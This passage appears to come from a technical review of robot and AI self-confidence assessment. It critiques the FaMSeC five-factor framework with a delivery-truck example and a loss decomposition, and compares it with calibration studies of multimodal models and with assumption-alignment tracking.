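Another possibility is that the solver report was partly a second measure of how hard the job was. The road networks in the 2025 plot were also used in a human study, and solver quality on them seems to have varied with difficulty. People who saw both reports may therefore have had two rough measures of difficulty and little information about the planner. A cleaner experiment would keep the road network fixed, change only the planner, and let participants choose between cancelling and paying for a better plan.

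Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a good sign because they think it indicates that participants adjusted their expectations to a truck that often failed, and did not trust it more simply because it came with reports. That is possible, but a small average change could also mean that the reports barely affected trust. Comparing how often each group approved jobs likely to succeed and jobs likely to fail would be more informative.

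A control group without reports also can't show whether the content of the reports mattered, because any message about confidence might make people more careful, even one unrelated to the job. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed addressed this in *"I'm Confident This Will End Poorly"* (2022) by comparing real FaMSeC reports with randomly generated ones. Israelsen and colleagues describe the findings as similar to those of the 255-person study. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, cite the experiment as evidence that such reports improve both people's decisions about when to rely on a robot and the team's performance.

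Random reports are in one way a stricter control than no reports, because they look just like real ones. But they can mislead anyone who follows them, so the difference in results between people given real reports and people given random ones includes both the benefit of the real reports and the harm of the random ones. Measuring the benefit alone still requires a group that gets no reports.

Israelsen and colleagues also cite the event-triggered study as evidence from human participants, but the supervisor in its live demonstrations was the paper's first author.

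### When is an agent's confidence informative?

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) suggests that confidence can be useless if the software behind it is too weak. The researchers studied classifiers that identify what a person is doing from video or wearable sensors. A robot acts on the classifier's answer if the answer's uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise falls back on a safer behaviour. For this to work, wrong answers should tend to have higher uncertainty than right ones.

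The researchers trained the same network on between 5% and 70% of the data and looked for the accuracy at which uncertainty began to rank errors reliably. That accuracy was about 33% on a dataset with 20 activities, 58% on one with seven and 70% on one with eight. At lower accuracies, the ranking was weak and varied between training runs.

On the seven-activity dataset, the method of calculating uncertainty made little difference, as six alternatives each agreed with a standard measure on at least 97.8% of decisions to act or defer. The threshold for acting mattered much more. When the robot acted only on the most confident 10% of answers, its error rate fell from 36.5% to 19.9%.

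These accuracy levels don't apply to FaMSeC as minimum success rates for a truck. In a classifier, the same network produces both the answer and the confidence, so a poor network is likely to be poor at both. FaMSeC makes its forecast by simulating the policy in a model, so a truck with a good model can correctly forecast failure on every job. More plausibly, the *model* has to reach some minimum quality before the expected outcome is useful, and nobody has measured that minimum.

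The result about thresholds probably carries over. The power $k$ in the expected outcome formula changes the scores but never their order, so a dispatcher who adjusts the cut-off to match will approve the same jobs. Choosing the cut-off well matters more than choosing $k$. Gaus and colleagues suggest basing the cut-off on the relative costs of an error and a deferral, much as the dispatcher did in choosing 75%.

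On the seven-activity dataset, their classifier was also more confident about activities missing from its training (74% on average) than about familiar ones (66%). It apparently assigned each new activity to the most similar familiar one. FaMSeC's surrogate for the trusted solver could have a similar problem on unfamiliar road networks.

Yang and colleagues tested self-assessment in agents very different from the delivery truck. They gave 100 simulated household tasks to each of eight multimodal models, which process images as well as text. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Before each task, the model predicted which requirements it would meet and gave its confidence in that prediction. It made further judgments during and after the task. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered, for instance by making the agent drop something it was holding.

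Before the tasks, the models mostly predicted near-complete success. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy ranged from 14 to 55 percentage points. Their confidence still helped distinguish correct forecasts from incorrect ones. In a random pair with one of each, the correct forecast had the higher confidence 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model.

The models often missed setbacks during the tasks. In one run, a model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress. The simulator then made it drop the mop, and the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing relevant had changed. Such mistakes also affected the forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its estimate of how much it would complete rose by 31 percentage points on average, while the accuracy of the forecast fell by 27.

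The size of these errors is weak evidence about FaMSeC, because the models stated their confidence without simulating hundreds of runs and comparing the results with an evaluator's standard, as FaMSeC does. But FaMSeC's forecasts could still be overconfident if its model of the world is too optimistic, and the remedy that Yang and colleagues tried would apply to those forecasts too.

They compared each model's stated confidence with its results on some of the tasks, and used the pattern to correct its confidence on the others. This cut the average gap for forecasts made before the task to between 7 and 13 points. A fleet with a log could do the same. If its trucks had succeeded on only 70% of the jobs for which they forecast 90%, the software could report 70% for such jobs instead. This would use past performance without a measure of similarity, as long as the new jobs resemble the logged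 ones overall.

The correction needs results from a fair number of completed tasks, so it can't help a new fleet. It also preserves the order of the forecasts. If the truck's model gives 90% to both an easy route and a route past the gang's hideout, both will drop to 70%, and the dispatcher still won't know which one to cancel.

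## Is the division into five complete, or arbitrary?

In 2025, Israelsen and colleagues called the five factors "not necessarily exhaustive" and said that others could reasonably be proposed. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues had already suggested adding factors for use during or after a task. The five factors also don't all apply to every task. If an MDP describes the task perfectly and its rewards match the user's wishes exactly, interpretation and model validity have nothing to measure.

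The defence of the five factors is that they follow the parts of a decision process. This is not very convincing by itself, because people can divide the process in many ways. A designer who treated the sensors and the motors as separate parts would end up with seven factors. A harder test is whether the factors account for the whole gap between the result the agent's model predicts and the result the user gets.

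### Adding up the losses

The FaMSeC papers don't contain the identity used here for that test. Let $G(\pi,W,R)$ be the average total that policy $\pi$ earns in world $W$ under rewards $R$. The agent's model of the world is $\hat W$, the rewards it assumes are $\hat R$, and the best policy according to both is $\hat\pi^*$. The policy its planner really finds is $\pi$, the user's true preferences are $R$, and the required result is $z^*$. Then

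$$
\begin{aligned}
G(\pi,W,R)-z^*={}&\big[G(\hat\pi^*,\hat W,\hat R)-z^*\big]\\
&-\big[G(\hat\pi^*,\hat W,\hat R)-G(\pi,\hat W,\hat R)\big]\\
&+\big[G(\pi,W,\hat R)-G(\pi,\hat W,\hat R)\big]\\
&+\big[G(\pi,W,R)-G(\pi,W,\hat R)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The real margin over the standard is the best margin possible under the agent's model, minus the loss from an imperfect planner, plus the change when the real world replaces the model, plus the change when the user's true preferences replace the assumed ones. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation always holds, provided both sets of rewards use the same units, for example with a step on the road subtracting 100 points in each.

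Suppose the truck has to break even, with the nominal rewards and no discounting. In its model, the best plan always delivers in four steps. Its planner finds a route that takes five steps in half the runs and six in the rest. Roadworks missing from the model add two and a half steps on average. The dispatcher would also deduct an average of 300 points per run for crushed doughnuts, which the software ignores.

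| Term | Change | Average total so far | Matching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan in the agent's model | +600 | 600 | Expected outcome |
| Planner misses the best plan | −150 | 450 | Solver quality |
| Real world replaces the model | −250 | 200 | Model validity |
| True preferences replace the assumed ones | −300 | −100 | Interpretation |

The simulations promise 450 points, but the job falls 100 short of the standard.

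The division is not arbitrary, since four of the factors match the four terms. Past performance matches none of them, because it is a kind of evidence rather than a source of error. A log of the truck's own rewards would average 200 points, which combines the first three terms. Someone would also have to record the dispatcher's complaints to find the −100. Past performance is still useful, because a log can reveal a loss before anyone knows its cause. Israelsen and colleagues partly treat it as evidence too when they suggest that the agent could use its experience to learn how the other factors depend on one another.

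Expected outcome matches less exactly than the table suggests. It measures the 600 only if the planner is optimal. An agent that simulates its actual policy estimates 450, and solver quality then helps explain that estimate and should not reduce it further.

The sizes of the last two terms also depend on the order of replacement. Suppose potholes crush the doughnuts, and the agent's model has no potholes. If the dispatcher's preferences replace the assumed ones first, nothing changes, because no doughnuts are damaged in the model. Replacing the model with the real world then lowers the average by 550 points. The total loss is the same as before, but all of it now counts as a modelling error. Averaging the two orders would assign 400 points to the model and 150 to the preferences, but averaging is only a convention. This may be why the group has had trouble separating interpretation from model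 validity.

A designer also can't assume that fixing one term will recover the points listed beside it. The four-step route might cross a bridge that is actually closed, forcing the truck to double back and take eight extra steps. The truck would then earn −200 points by its own rewards, compared with 200 on its current route. A better planner would therefore raise the predicted result by 150 points but lower the actual result by 400.

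The factor scores can't be added together like the terms, because they use different scales and some measure the size of an error but not its direction. Israelsen and colleagues mention that the truck could get lucky if the gang's motorcycles break down. The real-world term would then be positive, but a goodness-of-fit score would fall because the gang would no longer be moving as the model predicted.

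### Where does training data belong?

The boundaries between the factors have moved since 2018. In the 2018 definitions, model validity depends on whether the agent's models "and associated training data" are good enough proxies for the real world, and solver quality also depends on whether the training data suit the problem. A single flaw in the data could therefore lower both scores.

In 2025, Israelsen and colleagues removed training data from the question that defines model validity, although they kept "data" in the factor's name. A footnote now explains that model validity tests whether the model is good enough, while solver quality tests whether the solver has enough data, assuming the model is good enough.

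The identity supports this separation for an agent that has both a model and a planner. If the truck learned its steering probabilities only on dry days, its model will be wrong in the rain, and the loss counts under the real-world term. If its model is right but the truck practised only on small-town maps, the loss in a city counts under the planner term.

Model quality and solver quality are harder to separate when the same data train both the model and the policy. Many learning agents build a world model from recorded runs, then learn a policy by practising inside that model. If the recordings contain no snow, the model mispredicts skids and the policy never learns to recover from them. One could still calculate both terms, but the policy might look excellent because the model has no snow to test it on.

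Some agents learn a policy directly from experience and have no model. The first three terms are then undefined, since there is no $\hat W$ with which to calculate a predicted result. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, full predictions of outcomes are much harder to obtain for such agents.

### What the real-world term hides

The identity accounts for every loss. If the camera fails or another truck blocks the road, the loss goes into the real-world term, which covers whatever changes when reality replaces the model. But an agent that can assign every loss to a term afterwards may still be unable to detect its cause beforehand. DARPA's coverage criterion, which requires an assessment to capture every influence on competence, is therefore much harder to satisfy. Most of the causes FaMSeC misses belong in the real-world term, but its model validity factor has no good way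 to detect them.

**Perception** is the gap that Israelsen and colleagues concede most openly. They assume the agent perceives the world well enough and call this a temporary simplification. The earlier scheme by Hutchins and colleagues, which used hand-set confidence levels, did include sensing. Even if an agent plans with uncertain beliefs about its state, the five factors wouldn't account for limits in the perception that produces those beliefs.

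A goodness-of-fit test may not help, because the log comes from the same sensors. Suppose the roadside sensors always place the gang one junction north of its real position. The recorded movements could still match the model well, and the truck would plan its routes to avoid the wrong junction. The error might not become clear until the gang captured the truck one junction away from the gang's logged position.

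Hardware counts as part of the context, not the agent. A worn wheel would make the steering less reliable than the model assumes, so the resulting loss belongs to the real-world term. An overheating processor might instead reduce the number of futures that tree search can simulate before each move, which would add to the planner's loss. If the agent had scored its planner while the processor was cool, that score would be out of date once the processor overheated.

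Conlon and colleagues list "platform degradation" among the things that make it hard for people to understand what a robot can do. Ramesh and colleagues developed "robot vitals" to detect it. Israelsen and colleagues say this method tracks changes in the entropy (unpredictability) of physical signals that may indicate a drop in a mobile robot's performance. They object that such signals are not directly related to the competence of the decision-making software. That is a fair reason to leave vitals out of a theory of decision-making, but a dispatcher still needs to know whether a truck's brakes are failing before sending it out.

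**Missing skills** cause a different problem. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting et al., 2022) argues that a robot must determine whether it has the algorithms a task needs before it compares its likely performance with a standard. FaMSeC starts from an MDP whose actions are already listed. If the dispatcher wants the doughnuts carried to the counter and the truck has no arm, the truck's software could still predict a successful trip to the bakery and report high confidence. A well-designed interpretation score would reflect the mismatch, but only if the agent could compare the request with a list of what the truck can do.

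*iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) generates such a list automatically for robots that use language models. The system uses the robot's configuration files and running software to write a plain-text description of its body, sensors and available functions. The file marks anything the evidence doesn't settle as unknown. It also distinguishes between whether a command was accepted and what physically happened. For the simulated robot in the tests, a "successful" gripper command means only that the fingers moved as instructed. Whether the robot is still holding the object is listed as unknown, because no sensor can detect it.

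An AI coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol then had to write a program that made the robot pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. With the description, it produced a program that passed verification in 50 minutes, and 4 of its 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without the description, it failed on all 19 attempts and used up its 110-minute budget. Each condition was run once, in simulation. The robot was capable of the task, so the comparison measures how much the description helps with a feasible job, not whether the agent would refuse an impossible one, which is the decision a dispatcher would most want it to get right.

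Israelsen and colleagues deliberately leave out **other agents** by limiting their framework to one agent at a time. Two trucks could each correctly forecast a 95% chance of success if sent out alone, but block each other on a single-lane bridge if sent out together. Even the gang is only a set of transition probabilities in the truck's model. If the gang learned the truck's usual routes, those probabilities would change because of the truck's own behaviour, and old runs would predict new ones less well with every delivery.

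No list can include a hazard that nobody imagined. Israelsen and colleagues accept that their statistics miss some unknown unknowns, and that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. But it can sometimes notice the effects of an unforeseen hazard, such as a truck repeatedly falling behind schedule for no known reason.

### Checking assumptions one by one

Assumption-alignment tracking divides the problem much more finely. Researchers mostly at Brigham Young University developed it, and Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, give the fuller account. It works in three stages:

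1. The designer lists the assumptions behind each of the robot's algorithms and writes a small program, called an alignment checker, for each one. One checker might test whether the camera image is clear, and another whether the robot moves straight when told to. A few progress checkers record how far and how fast the robot has travelled.
2. As the robot works, it combines the checkers' results into a list of numbers that describes its current situation.
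3. The robot finds the most similar situations in its past runs. It sees how much longer than planned those runs took and adjusts its present plan accordingly.

Suppose a delivery has a 75-minute deadline. The truck has driven for 20 minutes, and the planned time remaining is 40 minutes. In the three most similar past situations, the rest of the trip took 1, 1.25 and 2 times as long as planned. At those ratios, this trip would take 60, 70 or 100 minutes in total. If the three situations are weighted 50%, 30% and 20% by similarity, the truck has an 80% chance of arriving on time.

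Gautam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach its charger in four mazes. They disturbed its camera and wheels by varying amounts, with 41 runs in each maze. The robot took longer to finish when it detected more violated assumptions per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The predictor, trained on two of the mazes, could distinguish successes from failures in the other two from the start of a run.

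FaMSeC leaves open how much each earlier run should count towards past performance, and the transfer to new mazes is relevant to this problem. Assumption tracking treats two situations as similar if the same assumptions hold in both, without comparing the maps. A run in another town could therefore be very informative if the sensors and steering were behaving the same way.

Cao and colleagues added two more case studies. In one, a simulated robot crossed a grid using a policy from value iteration, but its MDP had one or two errors, such as wrong walls or rewards. In the other, a real robot arm had to arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds. In all three studies, the predictor could distinguish successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. For the charger robot and the arm, whose cameras covered the whole scene, the alignment checkers gave useful warnings much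 earlier than the progress checkers.

Some predictions failed when conditions changed. The charger robot's training runs included wheels that pulled slightly to one side. When the researchers later made the wheels pull more than twice as hard as in any training run, the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the fault, but the predictor kept forecasting success for some time because no training run resembled the new situation. In a test with the arm, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects was faulty, so the alignment checkers, used alone, wrongly predicted success. The progress checkers had no information about the cause, but they showed within about 40 seconds that the job was going badly.

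*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) later added a second-level assessment that determines whether the first prediction is correct. FaMSeC has no equivalent. The closest thing is the one-way dependence between its factors, which means that a bad model score can be a reason to doubt a good forecast.

Writing the checkers takes a lot of work. The charger robot's algorithms needed about 1,100 lines of code, while the self-assessment needed over 2,700. This supports the FaMSeC group's objection that checking every assumption could be a bigger job than the task itself. But Cao and colleagues found that a robot doesn't need every checker. After a tenth of the mission, each subset they tried predicted success well, including one with only the sensor checkers, because one fault tends to violate several assumptions. The researchers chose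 the disturbances themselves, though, and wrote checkers for the parts they disturbed, so a smaller set might do worse against unplanned faults.

Neither approach includes the other:

| Problem with a delivery | The five factors | Assumption tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | Detectable only through its effects on the log | Detectable early, with a checker for image noise |
| Wheels that pull to one side | Model validity, once the truck has driven for a while | Detectable early; the forecast needs similar past faults |
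| Planner that always takes a needlessly long route | Solver quality | No warning if the route is consistent |
| Misunderstood command | Interpretation, which has no full formula | Outside the method, which takes the standard as given |
| Hazard that nobody listed | Past performance, if it has happened before | Progress checkers, once the truck falls behind |

The checkers don't catch the long route because, for the charger robot, a good plan meant one whose length stayed consistent, and a planner that always took the long route would meet that standard. Solver quality provides the comparison with a better planner that the robot would need to detect the waste.

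Assumption tracking has an advantage when something needs repair, because a mechanic can do more with "the camera is noisy" than with a low model validity score. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) uses the method to explain a robot's behaviour to people.

The two approaches could also be combined. Cao and colleagues suggest using self-confidence scores as progress checkers. Using alignment checkers as evidence for model validity might be even more useful. FaMSeC has no good way to score that factor before the first run on a new network, but a truck can test its camera and steering in the depot. Those tests wouldn't reveal the gang's habits, but they would cover some of the perception and hardware problems that the five factors now miss.

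### Dividing by method instead

A 2024 survey by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir sorts self-assessment methods by technique, not by where the error arises. Israelsen and colleagues summarize its three families: test-based methods use statistics to compare predictions with results, learning-based methods train a model of the agent's competence in different situations, and knowledge-based methods reason from facts that experts have written down. They place FaMSeC mainly in the test-based family but call it something of a hybrid, because it learns its surrogate for the trusted solver and relies on experts for its standards.

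A designer could use any of the three techniques to estimate any of the four terms in the identity, so this division is not an alternative to the five factors. It is more useful as a reminder of what a mostly statistical framework is likely to miss.

Learning-based methods can detect problems that no designer listed. The competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues use human feedback to learn which situations they need help in. If a dispatcher sometimes approves and sometimes refuses the same move in situations that the truck records as identical, the record may be missing something the dispatcher can see. Such inconsistency would be evidence of poor coverage, the part of interpretation for which FaMSeC has no method. But the dispatcher has to supervise many runs before the pattern appears, while FaMSeC can score a new road network from simulations alone.

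Knowledge-based methods are better suited to hardware and missing skills. Israelsen and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle, developed by Aguado and colleagues, that uses structured knowledge about itself to diagnose faults and reconfigure its systems. Such a vehicle can infer that a broken thruster rules out a certain manoeuvre, even if it has never tried that manoeuvre with the thruster broken. FaMSeC would need a new transition model before its simulations showed any effect from the broken thruster.

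These systems are limited by what the experts wrote down. *Can you do this?* (2020), an earlier paper by Frasca and colleagues on robots that answer questions about their abilities, did not yet include simulations for actions and tasks that the robot had never performed. The FaMSeC truck can run such simulations for an unfamiliar road network if somebody has given it a model of the roads and the gang.
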